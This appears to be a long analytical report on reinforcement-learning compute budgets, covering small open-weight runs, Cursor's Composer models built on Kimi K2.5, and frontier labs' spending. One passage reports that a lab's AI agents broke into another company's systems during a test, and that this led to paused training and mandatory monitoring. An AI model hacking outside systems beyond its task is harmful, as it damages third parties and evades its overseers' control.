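| SimpleRL-Zoo (2025), Qwen2.5-32B | $5,737 | Average 35.3 → 40.9 | No |
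| Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), Qwen2.5-7B | $6,300 | Average 35.1 → 48.5 | No |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (2026), with Nvidia | 1,408 GPU-hours, about $12,000 | AutomationBench-AA 34.0 → 57.7 | Not stated |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025), QwQ-32B | About $100,000, unconfirmed | AIME 2024 76.6 → 78.8 | Yes |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (2025), Qwen2.5-32B | $103,000 | Average 35.3 → 43.6 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025), DeepSeek-V3 | $294,000; 147,000 H800-hours | AIME 2024 15.6 → 77.9 (R1-Zero) | No |
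| INTELLECT-3 (2025), GLM-4.5-Air | Up to 740,000 H200-hours | AIME 2024 90.8, against 84.6 for Z.ai's version | No |
| Fast Ask (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 hours, cost not published | Spreadsheet questions 56.25 → 66.25 | Not stated |

Only INTELLECT-2 is known to have dispersed its rollouts, and its gain was among the smallest. Teams with the cheapest runs had little reason to disperse them, since cutting the cost of a $600 run by a third saves $200.

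### What counts as reproducing the frontier

By the end of 2025, small developers had clearly caught up with R1's original maths scores. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, lower than six of the seven open-weight models that Senghaas and colleagues compared. A high AIME score is no longer a good measure of distance from the frontier, because most of those models scored between 83% and 92% and the test has too few problems to separate them further.

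On Humanity's Last Exam, which leaves more room for improvement, INTELLECT-3 scored 14.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model in the comparison, scored 17.9%. INTELLECT-3 led DeepSeek-V3.2 on competition maths but trailed it on every broader test in the table. The comparison includes no closed models, so it understates the distance to the frontier.

Frontier labs now compete mainly on long tasks with tools. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests the repair of real software, and 74.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks. SemiAnalysis attributes a major part of those scores to RL. In their introduction, Senghaas and colleagues claim an advantage over much larger open models on "agentic" benchmarks, meaning long tasks of this kind, but their results table covers only exam questions and programming problems.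 They trained on software repair and web research, and named more of that training as the next step.

The 2026 tool-use runs show that a small budget can improve a model a good deal on such tasks. But each developer chose its own test, and no published result compares a small-budget model with Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro or Terminal-Bench. Only Fast Ask was compared with a frontier model on the same test, which covered spreadsheet lookups with at most 15 turns.

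## How much of the result comes from the open-weight base model?

Cursor, a coding-tool company, has published a comparison with frontier models on long software tasks, though its budget was substantial. It built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and used GPUs in three regions to train it. Cursor later improved the model without changing the base, then moved to larger models that it trained with a partner. This history helps separate what the base contributes from what further training adds.

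Cursor's launch post did not name the base model. After reports identified it, co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that Cursor should have mentioned it, according to Dataconomy (2026). In a reply that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used K2.5 under a commercial partnership through the cloud company Fireworks AI.

### What Cursor added to Kimi K2.5

K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes a first stage of continued pretraining, in which Cursor resumed pretraining from the released weights on new text, mostly code. Most of this stage used passages of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase used passages of 256,000 tokens, and in a final phase the model was trained to imitate solutions to selected coding tasks.

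Cursor then ran large-scale RL in simulated Cursor sessions with the real product's tools. It updated all of the weights, whereas Prime Intellect's hosted service trains only a small adapter. Fireworks AI generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After each step, the learner uploaded only the changes in the weights to ordinary cloud storage, and each cluster used them to rebuild the new model. The changes took up a few gigabytes, well below the 26 GB that a simple extrapolation from small models suggested, so weight delivery was not a serious obstacle at a trillion parameters.

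The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and two frontier models of the time. CursorBench consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists of bug fixes in public software projects. The models' developers reported the figures in brackets. The others come from Cursor's tests, except the Terminal-Bench score of 58.0 for Opus 4.6, which is from the official leaderboard.

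| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6 on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, but trailed GPT-5.4 on CursorBench, SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench. Its measured gain over its base model, K2.5, depends heavily on who tested K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points using Cursor's score for K2.5 and 0.7 points using Moonshot's. Composer 2 had trained for its whole RL run inside Cursor's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, and K2.5 had not. Some of the 25-point gain on CursorBench must therefore come from familiarity with Cursor's tools and the way its engineers phrase requests.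 The gain on Terminal-Bench is harder to dismiss, since Composer 2 beat even Moonshot's own figure for K2.5 by 11 points.

### Whether a better base makes RL work better

Cursor tested this on a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B. It gave copies of the model three amounts of continued pretraining, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Cursor then trained each copy to imitate the same small set of examples and put it through an identical RL run. The copies with lower loss, meaning they predicted text more accurately, earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, concludes that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent.

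"Reliably" is a strong word for a result based on three points from one small model. The experiment also stopped every run after the same number of steps, so the weaker copies may have learned more slowly but been able to reach the same performance with more training. The result still agrees with the academic results in the previous section, where the same amount of RL helped some base models far more than others.

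Loss did not decide Cursor's choice among entire base models, however. Cursor compared K2.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-5, and ignored their scores on agent benchmarks because RL changes those skills so much. K2.5 scored highest on knowledge of programming libraries, with 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 was better than K2.5 at keeping track of a file through many edits and at predicting Cursor's private code. The result on private code seems to conflict with a post by Sanger, who wrote that K2.5 had proved the strongest on tests of this kind. The technical report also gives a practical reason for choosing K2.5, which ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

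Some researchers think that RL mostly makes a model choose more consistently among solutions its base could already find, rather than teaching it new ones. The $25 training method in the previous section fits that view, since it matched far costlier RL runs. If these researchers are right, RL cannot take a model past the limit set by its base. But Cursor tracked both the average score and "best-of-K", the chance that at least one of K attempts at a task succeeds, and both rose throughout the run. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model learned new ways to solve problems.

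Tasks that only the trained model appears to solve don't prove that RL gave it new abilities. Suppose a base model solves a task in 2% of attempts and RL raises that to 30%. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds then rises from 15% to 94%, even though the base model could already solve the task. To find out whether RL added new abilities, Cursor would have to sample the base model hundreds of times on the tasks it appears to fail.

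### What the compute shares count

In a March post reproduced by Dataconomy, Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer 2.5を発表* puts the share of additional training and RL at 85%, which leaves 15% for the base. Both versions started from the same K2.5 checkpoint.

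For DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, pretraining accounted for about 95% of the GPU cost of the final runs. A free base model therefore saves a developer like Cursor a much smaller share of the total cost than it would have saved someone reproducing R1.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that Composer 2 used four times the compute of its base model, K2.5, so Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot had. Composer 2.5 used 6.7 times the base model's compute, and Cursor's part was 5.7 times. Cursor's compute therefore rose about 1.9-fold from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5. Sanger called the RL for Composer 2 "a 4x scale-up", which could mean four times the RL behind an earlier Composer model or could restate Robinson's ratio.

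Neither share comes with a unit, which matters because RL uses less of a GPU's peak speed than pretraining does. Pretraining might run at 25% of peak and RL at 10%, both within the ranges Denain and Wu assumed. At those speeds, if Robinson's quarter refers to GPU-hours, the base accounts for about 45% of the FLOP behind Composer 2. If it refers to FLOP, the base accounts for only about 12% of the GPU-hours.

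The difference also affects what Cursor probably paid. The estimates below assume that Moonshot trained K2.5 on 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V3, and use October's average H100 rent of $2.74 an hour. Under these assumptions, K2.5's final training run would have cost about $9 million.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute from the base | About 25% | About 15% |
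| Cursor's own training, as a multiple of the base | 3 | 5.7 |
| Cost of Cursor's training if the shares count GPU-hours | About $26 million | About $50 million |
| Cost of Cursor's training if the shares count FLOP | About $65 million | About $120 million |

These are rough figures. If K2.5 was trained on twice as many tokens, every cost doubles. The bottom row treats all of Cursor's work as RL, although some of it was continued pretraining, which uses GPUs more efficiently. Cursor also trained on newer chips in low-precision formats, which may have been cheaper per FLOP.

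Robinson's phrase "the compute spent on the final model" also seems to exclude failed and experimental runs at both companies, and it leaves unclear whether "the base" includes the post-training Moonshot had already given K2.5. The base's share of the compute doesn't measure its share of the result. K2.5 accounted for perhaps a quarter of the compute, but it already scored 47% to 51% on Terminal-Bench without Cursor's help, and RL on an untrained network would have scored zero. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* credits post-training with most of the gains over the base, but that claim leaves out what the base could already do, and Fireworks sells the post-training platform.

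Composer 2.5 gives cleaner evidence of what further training can do, because its base model stayed the same. Cursor raised its own compute 1.9-fold, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and added a new way of correcting individual mistakes within a rollout. The score rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Both were within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, although GPT-5.5 reached 82.7% on Terminal-Bench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in independent tests by Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a coding index, against 67 for Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at high settings. It cost 44 cents per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7. So a year-old argument that the base model determines the outcome looks too strong, at least in coding, where more training on the same weights was enough to keep up with a newer Claude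 model.

### The move to a larger base

Cursor still wanted its own base model. Robinson had said in March that the company would do full pretraining in future. In April, Cursor announced a partnership with Elon Musk's AI company and said that limited computing power was holding back its models, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company, obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for joint work.

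Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that the partners were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's compute, the new model would use about 67 times as much as K2.5. The company had access to Colossus 2, a data centre that it described as having a million H100-equivalents.

SpaceX agreed to the purchase in June and completed it on 14 August, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The first joint model, Grok 4.5, had come out in July. It was trained on tens of thousands of GB300 GPUs, which are from the same Blackwell generation as the B200, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor's product. It also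 reports that the data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which inflated the CursorBench score by an unknown amount.

Later versions provide less evidence about the value of a base. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 had a larger base than Grok 4.6 and a longer RL run on harder tasks. Its score on a new version of Terminal-Bench rose from 20.3% to 37.6%, but because both changed at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November.

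### What Cursor shows about smaller firms

Cursor's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion in February to $3 billion by the end of April, and more than 3,000 customers each paid it at least $100,000 a year, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. StartupCafe's *Programarea fără programator se perfecționează* reports that Cursor raised $2.3 billion in November 2025. On the estimates above, its own training for Composer 2 cost 1% to 3% of a year's revenue, and 17 to 43 times the likely maximum cost of INTELLECT-3.

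Cursor's product helped at least as much as its money. Engineers' sessions gave Cursor realistic tasks and a private benchmark. Cursor also gets continuous feedback by running RL on real user interactions, and it says that it releases improved checkpoints several times a day. It already had a service for running untrusted code, which could host the practice environments. A university has the same access to K2.5 but lacks these other resources.

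A company that had never pretrained a frontier model came close to the best models in a single field by starting from another developer's weights and spending tens of millions of dollars. A smaller firm with a narrower field, such as Ramp with spreadsheet questions, can do something similar for less. Neither case shows that a small budget can produce a model that is strong in all fields, and when Cursor set out to build one, it used SpaceX's data centres.

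### Who pays for strong base models

All of these savings depend on a company paying for pretraining and then giving the weights away. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took a small share of research computing at Z.ai and MiniMax. If the share was similar at Moonshot, developing K2.5 cost it roughly $38 million to $70 million in computing, compared with about $9 million for the final run. Cursor avoided that entire development cost, not only the quarter mentioned in Robinson's post.

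The strongest open-weight models mostly come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the largest share of any country, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in the story, but the download figure comes from Hugging Face. In the United States, Nvidia has committed $26 billion over five years to open models, and Google, OpenAI and the non-profit Allen Institute also publish weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At $5.2 billion a year, Nvidia's commitment would pay for developing a model like K2.5 dozens of times over, if the company spends it on such models.

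Nvidia profits when more companies train and run models, because they use its GPUs. The Chinese firms' motives are more mixed. Moonshot gives away its models' weights but also sells access to the models, at about a third of Anthropic's price for Claude Fable 5. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* notes that published weights can go abroad without an export licence, and that government-backed models in Japan and Singapore already build on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's work. In *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a Chinese blogger writing as FuneralAI argues that openness wins allies. When Washington considered restricting American companies' use of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open models, and K3 was not banned.

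Licences place little burden on small teams. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, allows commercial use, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Teams below both limits don't have to display it. Cursor's revenue in February was about eight times the revenue limit, which is why the missing name in its launch post mattered. Robinson said that Cursor was complying with its licence.

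The size of open-weight models is becoming a bigger obstacle to training them further than their licences. K3, the best free starting point, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights, which Moonshot published on 27 July, take up 1.56 terabytes, slightly more than the memory of a server with eight B200s. Anyone training K3 further therefore needs more than one such server for each copy that generates rollouts. Dispersed training was workable for models of K2.5's size because each copy could run on a single server.

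### Whether the releases will continue

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping praised open source in July and, in the same speech, called for security and control. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. China's planning ministry has tied the sharing of open models to compliance systems, and a standards body has begun drafting rules for their release and reuse.

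By autumn the balance had shifted towards control. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and that the same draft could limit the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. Alibaba, which in July had promised to publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, released a later flagship model without publishing its weights. Z.ai did publish the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews. One withheld model is not a general retreat from open weights, but it matters here because academic RL has usually started from Alibaba's models, as did most of the small runs in the previous section.

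A shortage of money or chips could also stop the releases. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter American rules on renting GPUs to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed new models because it lacked chips.

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so if the Chinese firms stopped releasing models tomorrow, small teams could keep improving K3, as Cursor did with K2.5 for two versions. But they would miss the new knowledge and skills that further pretraining brings, and the Qwen experiment suggests that each dollar they spent on RL would achieve less than it would on a newer base.

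### Training on closed models' outputs

Open base models may also benefit from frontier labs' spending, against those labs' will. A developer can buy answers from a closed model such as Claude through its paid interface and use them for distillation. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that much of the Chinese labs' progress came this way, and that several of the leading labs deny it. A satirical FuneralAI post treats the practice as ordinary and mentions firms that reach Claude through intermediaries to produce training data, but it names no company. Neither source measures how much capability a lab gains from distillation.

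At least some of the progress did not come from distilling other models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its large gain on the AIME through RL alone, without any worked solutions to imitate. The pretraining text of its V3 base could still have contained other models' answers, as almost any recent collection of web pages does. Distillation is also common among open developers with nothing to hide, and INTELLECT-3 is one example.

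Frontier labs' defences against distillation may now help show how much copied outputs contributed to Chinese base models. Anthropic described stronger measures in October, and frontier labs increasingly hide their models' full reasoning, so an imitator sees the answer without the steps that led to it. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that DeepSeek is struggling with these limits. If copied outputs mattered a great deal, the next Chinese base models should fall further behind than the chip shortage alone would explain, though the two effects will be hard to separate because the defences and the shortage arrived within months of each other. A lab that can no longer copy reasoning can still generate its own with RL, but this takes far more GPU time than buying answers did.

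## How large are frontier labs' reinforcement-learning budgets, and how wide is the gap?

The leading American labs have published how much their RL compute grew from one model to the next, but rarely the totals. Outsiders have estimated a few totals from hardware, prices and token counts. Most of what they know concerns 2025, when RL grew from a minor part of training into one comparable with pretraining.

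### From o1 to o3

In 2024, OpenAI launched o1, which made reasoning models widely known. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 kept improving with more RL compute. When OpenAI (2025) announced o3 in April, it said that it had raised training compute by another order of magnitude while scaling up RL and still seen clear gains.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that the tenfold rise refers to RL compute alone. At o3's launch, OpenAI showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, on which the earliest version of o1 had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%. If the chart had included pretraining compute, a model with so little would probably have failed nearly every problem. The inference is therefore strong, and it means that OpenAI multiplied its RL compute by ten in the four months between the two releases.

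The ratio alone gives no total, because Epoch AI could not establish how much RL compute o1 had used. As a rough guide, it used its early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP and $1 million for the RL of DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were close to o1's. DeepSeek's figures have since made that guide less reliable. R1-Zero's roughly 21 billion tokens correspond to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the estimated compute, yet DeepSeek's GPU bill of $294,000 was nearly a third of the estimated cost. Both can be true if the GPUs ran at about 2% of their peak arithmetic speed, or at up to 17% if every attempt ran to its maximum length. GPU-hours are therefore a safer basis than FLOP for comparing RL runs.

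Other developers were spending little on RL at the time. Nvidia disclosed using 140,000 H100-hours for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a model with 253 billion parameters. Epoch AI converts this to about 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of what Meta had used to pretrain the Llama model it was based on. For RL on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimates 460 million tokens and under 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost a few hundred dollars at most. Both models had first been trained on reasoning generated by other companies' models, so neither is a good guide to the cost of advancing the frontier.

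Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in a January 2025 essay, quoted by Epoch AI, that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working to raise that spending to "hundreds of millions and billions".

### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published that February, describes RL "at an unprecedented scale" and gives no figure. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), published in July, reports that the company used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute it had used before. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, gives the comparison as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3.

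R&D World reports a larger claim from Elon Musk, who said that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2, with a tenfold rise at Grok 3 and another at Grok 4. A tenfold rise in RL alone would raise total training by less than tenfold. If Grok 3 and Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining, and the rise made Grok 4's RL equal to its pretraining, then Grok 3's RL was about a tenth the size of its pretraining. Total training would have gone from 1.1 to 2 times the amount of pretraining, an increase of about 80%.

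Outside estimates are consistent with a larger increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4, though still less than fivefold. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls it the largest known training run. Musk's second tenfold step therefore probably refers to RL only.

Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total and cost $490 million in hardware and power. It warns of significant uncertainty because it relied on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. If "pretraining scale" means that RL took half of the GPU time, RL used 123 million H100-hours and cost about $245 million, consistent with Amodei's prediction six months earlier.

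The phrase could also mean equal FLOP. With pretraining at 25% of peak speed and RL at 5–10%, as in the estimates for Cursor, RL would then have taken 70–80% of the hours and cost up to about $400 million. If the phrase means equal time, RL at those speeds would account for only about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10²⁶ of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4's RL took roughly 800 to 1,300 times as many GPU-hours as R1's, depending on the reading. Besta and colleagues write that state-of-the-art reasoning training takes millions of GPU-hours and give R1 as an example, but R1's RL took far fewer than that and Grok 4's took far more.

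### The evidence for 2026

OpenAI has confirmed that it plans very large RL runs. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also delaying its largest planned frontier RL run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It took these steps because its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test and there were signs that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted "the large frontier RL run" on 28 August, presumably the same one. Neither post gives the run's FLOP, GPU-hours or cost.

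According to the August post, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all RL that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored. If rollouts make up 73% of a run's cost and all of them need monitoring, the total cost rises by about 15%. Small developers have no such requirement, but those who skip monitoring lose the protection it provides.

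We found no public estimate of RL compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026. The most recent estimate is for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *How well does RL scale*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that GPT-5 probably used about ten times as much RL compute as o3, because o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two benchmarks. He found about the same relation between o1 and o3, for which OpenAI had disclosed the ratio of RL compute. But GPT-5 might also need fewer tokens because of a better base model or training method, so this is weak evidence about its RL budget.

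Hardware estimates give a loose upper limit on RL budgets. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which together could supply the 246 million H100-hours behind Grok 4 in six days. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has some 700,000 H100-equivalents and would need about fifteen days. Labs also use these machines for other work, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts research, training and serving customers together. So the leading labs had enough hardware in 2026 to run RL many times larger than Grok 4's, but these estimates don't show that they did.

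The evidence from Chinese developers is uneven. DeepSeek disclosed GPU-hours for R1 in 2025, while Xiaomi has described its pretraining in detail. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives 27 trillion tokens for a model with 15 billion active parameters. That is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $4.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 30% of peak speed. To scale up post-training efficiently, Xiaomi trains several specialist models, using methods such as large-scale RL, and then uses them as teachers for a single general model. It attributes the better coding skills of a later model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, to more post-training compute.

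The evidence for Moonshot is indirect. Under the earlier assumptions about its K2.5 model, Cursor used between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train K2.5 further for Composer 2.5. If, as Denain and Wu estimate, final runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's research computing, no final RL run there can have taken more than that share.

A disclosed figure in the table comes from the developer, an estimated one from an outsider's calculation, and an inferred one from indirect evidence.

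| Model or run | RL compute, unless stated | Status |
|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 (2024–25) | Tenfold increase | Ratio disclosed, that it refers to RL alone inferred |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 H100-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | Hours disclosed, FLOP estimated |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 147,000 H800-hours, $294,000 | Disclosed, at an assumed rent |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Estimated |
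| Grok 3 to Grok 4 (2025) | Tenfold increase | Disclosed |
| Grok 4, all training | 246 million H100-hours, $490 million, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Estimated |
| Grok 4, RL only | At least 123 million H100-hours, $245–400 million | Inferred |
| GPT-5 (2025) | Ten times o3's | Inferred |
| Composer 2.5 (2026), all of Cursor's own training | 85% of total compute, about 0.6–1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Share disclosed, FLOP inferred |
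| OpenAI's largest planned run (2026) | Size unknown | Existence disclosed |
| Closed frontier models of 2026 | No public estimate found | None |

### Why growth was fast and what limits it

RL compute could grow tenfold in four months because RL started as a small part of the total training cost. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 5, roughly the proportion for R1. Raising RL tenfold, to 50, increases the total from 105 to 150, or 43%. A second tenfold increase, to 500, quadruples the total to 600. A third would bring the total to 5,100, more than eight times as much.

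A lab that spends as much on RL as on pretraining could at most double its RL budget by cutting pretraining, and only if it reused an old base model, as Cursor did with K2.5. It could also take compute from its experiments, since final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. That would work only once, and the lab would learn less about how to train the next model.

Once a lab has used up these options, its RL can grow only as fast as its total compute. Epoch AI estimated that growth at about fourfold a year when it wrote about reasoning models in 2025, and more recently at fivefold for frontier language models. At those rates, another tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months instead of four. Epoch AI expected RL to reach this limit perhaps within a year of o3's release. If xAI's description is accurate, xAI reached it within three months.

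Total compute also has limits. Epoch AI notes that AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so building data centres even faster would require dramatic economic changes. But the frontier labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they could grow for a while by taking a larger share.

Better methods can let a lab get more training from the same GPUs. xAI claims that new infrastructure and algorithms made Grok 4's training six times as compute-efficient. The company has not published the measurement behind this figure, but even a threefold gain would exceed the largest saving from scattered rollouts in the tests described earlier. A lab may also run short of problems suitable for training, and Epoch AI doubts that RL on maths and code carries over well to subjects where answers are harder to check.

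### The gap at three budgets

At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, a developer with $1 million can rent 500,000 H100-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI assumes that training uses 30% of that, or 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The budget therefore pays for

500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 930 times as large. The next table shows the same calculation for a tenth of the budget and for ten times the budget. It also shows the gap in GPU-hours, before and after a 37% saving from scattered rollouts, the largest saving in any of the tests described earlier.

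| Budget | H100-hours | FLOP | Grok 4's FLOP as a multiple | Grok 4's GPU-hours as a multiple | The same after a 37% saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50,000 | 5.4 × 10²² | 9,300 | 4,900 | 3,100 |
| $1 million | 500,000 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 930 | 490 | 310 |
| $10 million | 5 million | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 93 | 49 | 31 |

The gap is almost twice as wide in FLOP as in GPU-hours because Epoch AI's two figures for Grok 4 imply about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second from each H100, nearly double the rate assumed for the small developer. That rate is hard to reach in RL, where 5–20% of peak is a more usual assumption. At 10% of peak, the $1 million would pay for only 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The GPU-hour column doesn't depend on the FLOP rate, but it does depend on the rental price. At October's average of $2.74 per H100-hour, every gap is 37% wider.

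The comparison also overstates the gap for a small developer, because Grok 4's total includes pretraining, and a team that starts from open weights has to match only the RL. If Grok 4's RL took 123 million H100-hours, it used about 250 times the compute that $1 million can rent. A 37% saving would reduce that gap to about 155 times. For a team with $10 million, the gap would be about 25 times, or 15 after the saving.

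However, Grok 4 dates from July 2025. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year and RL kept its share, frontier RL a year later used about 600 million H100-hours, roughly 1,200 times what the $1 million team could buy. This is an extrapolation, since nobody outside the labs knows the size of the 2026 runs. At that rate, a fixed budget falls further behind in four months than scattering its rollouts would recover, because frontier compute grows 1.7-fold in that time, while a 37% saving stretches the budget 1.6-fold.

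Cursor is an example of what it takes to get close. Under the earlier assumptions, its own training for Composer 2.5 used 18 million to 45 million GPU-hours, a seventh to a third as many as Grok 4's RL, on an estimated budget of $50 million to $120 million.

### Dispersible work and affordable work

Rollouts are as independent of one another in a run of a billion as in a run of a thousand, so a run's size doesn't prevent a developer from dispersing them. But the developer must still be able to afford the run, and its total price depends much more on its size than on whether the work is dispersed.

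The lower estimate for Grok 4's RL is 123 million H100-hours, or about $246 million at $2 an hour. If rollouts took 73% of the hours, xAI could in principle have run 90 million of them on dispersed hardware. Renting those hours as multi-GPU servers from several clouds, at a 16–29% discount, would have cut the total bill to between $194 million and $217 million. Very few organisations can afford that but not $246 million.

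Even if volunteers had donated every rollout, the learner would have needed 33 million H100-hours, worth $66 million. Over 100 days, that is almost 14,000 H100s in constant use on a fast network, which few small developers could get at any price. The volunteers would have had to keep about 37,000 H100s busy for the same 100 days. Templar, the decentralised network described earlier, delivered about as much computing power in late 2025 as 3,000 H100s.

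In a small run, the learner must stay in one place, and it is the affordable part. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it fits on one eight-GPU server, which cost about $22 an hour to rent at October's average price.

With a 37% saving, dispersing a run across sites makes the difference between affording it and not only for developers who have between 63% and 100% of the single-site price. A firm with $3.5 million for a run that would cost $5 million at a single site is in that range, but a university with $100,000 that wants to match Grok 4's RL is far below it.

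Xiaomi's specialist teachers could let more of the work be dispersed, since each could have its own learner in a different place. That would spread the up-front commitment over several smaller clusters, perhaps with different owners. It would not by itself reduce GPU-hours, and a developer would still pay for the final stage that combines the specialists.

The largest companies can also spread their training across sites. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft, Google and others are building linked gigawatt-scale data centres, which would let them split a ten-gigawatt run into ten parts instead of finding all that power in one place. These companies have less to save on rent, since many own their GPUs, but spreading out the work eases one of the physical limits on how fast their total compute, and with it their RL, can grow.

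## What does ten times more reinforcement-learning compute buy?

By the estimates in the previous section, Grok 4's RL used about 250 times the compute that a team can rent for $1 million. The two models' scores would differ by a smaller factor, because each further gain in score takes far more compute than the last. Researchers therefore look at the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, which they mostly describe with one of two curves.

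### A fixed step or a ceiling

On the first curve, every tenfold increase adds the same number of points:

score = S + G × log₁₀(C / C₀)

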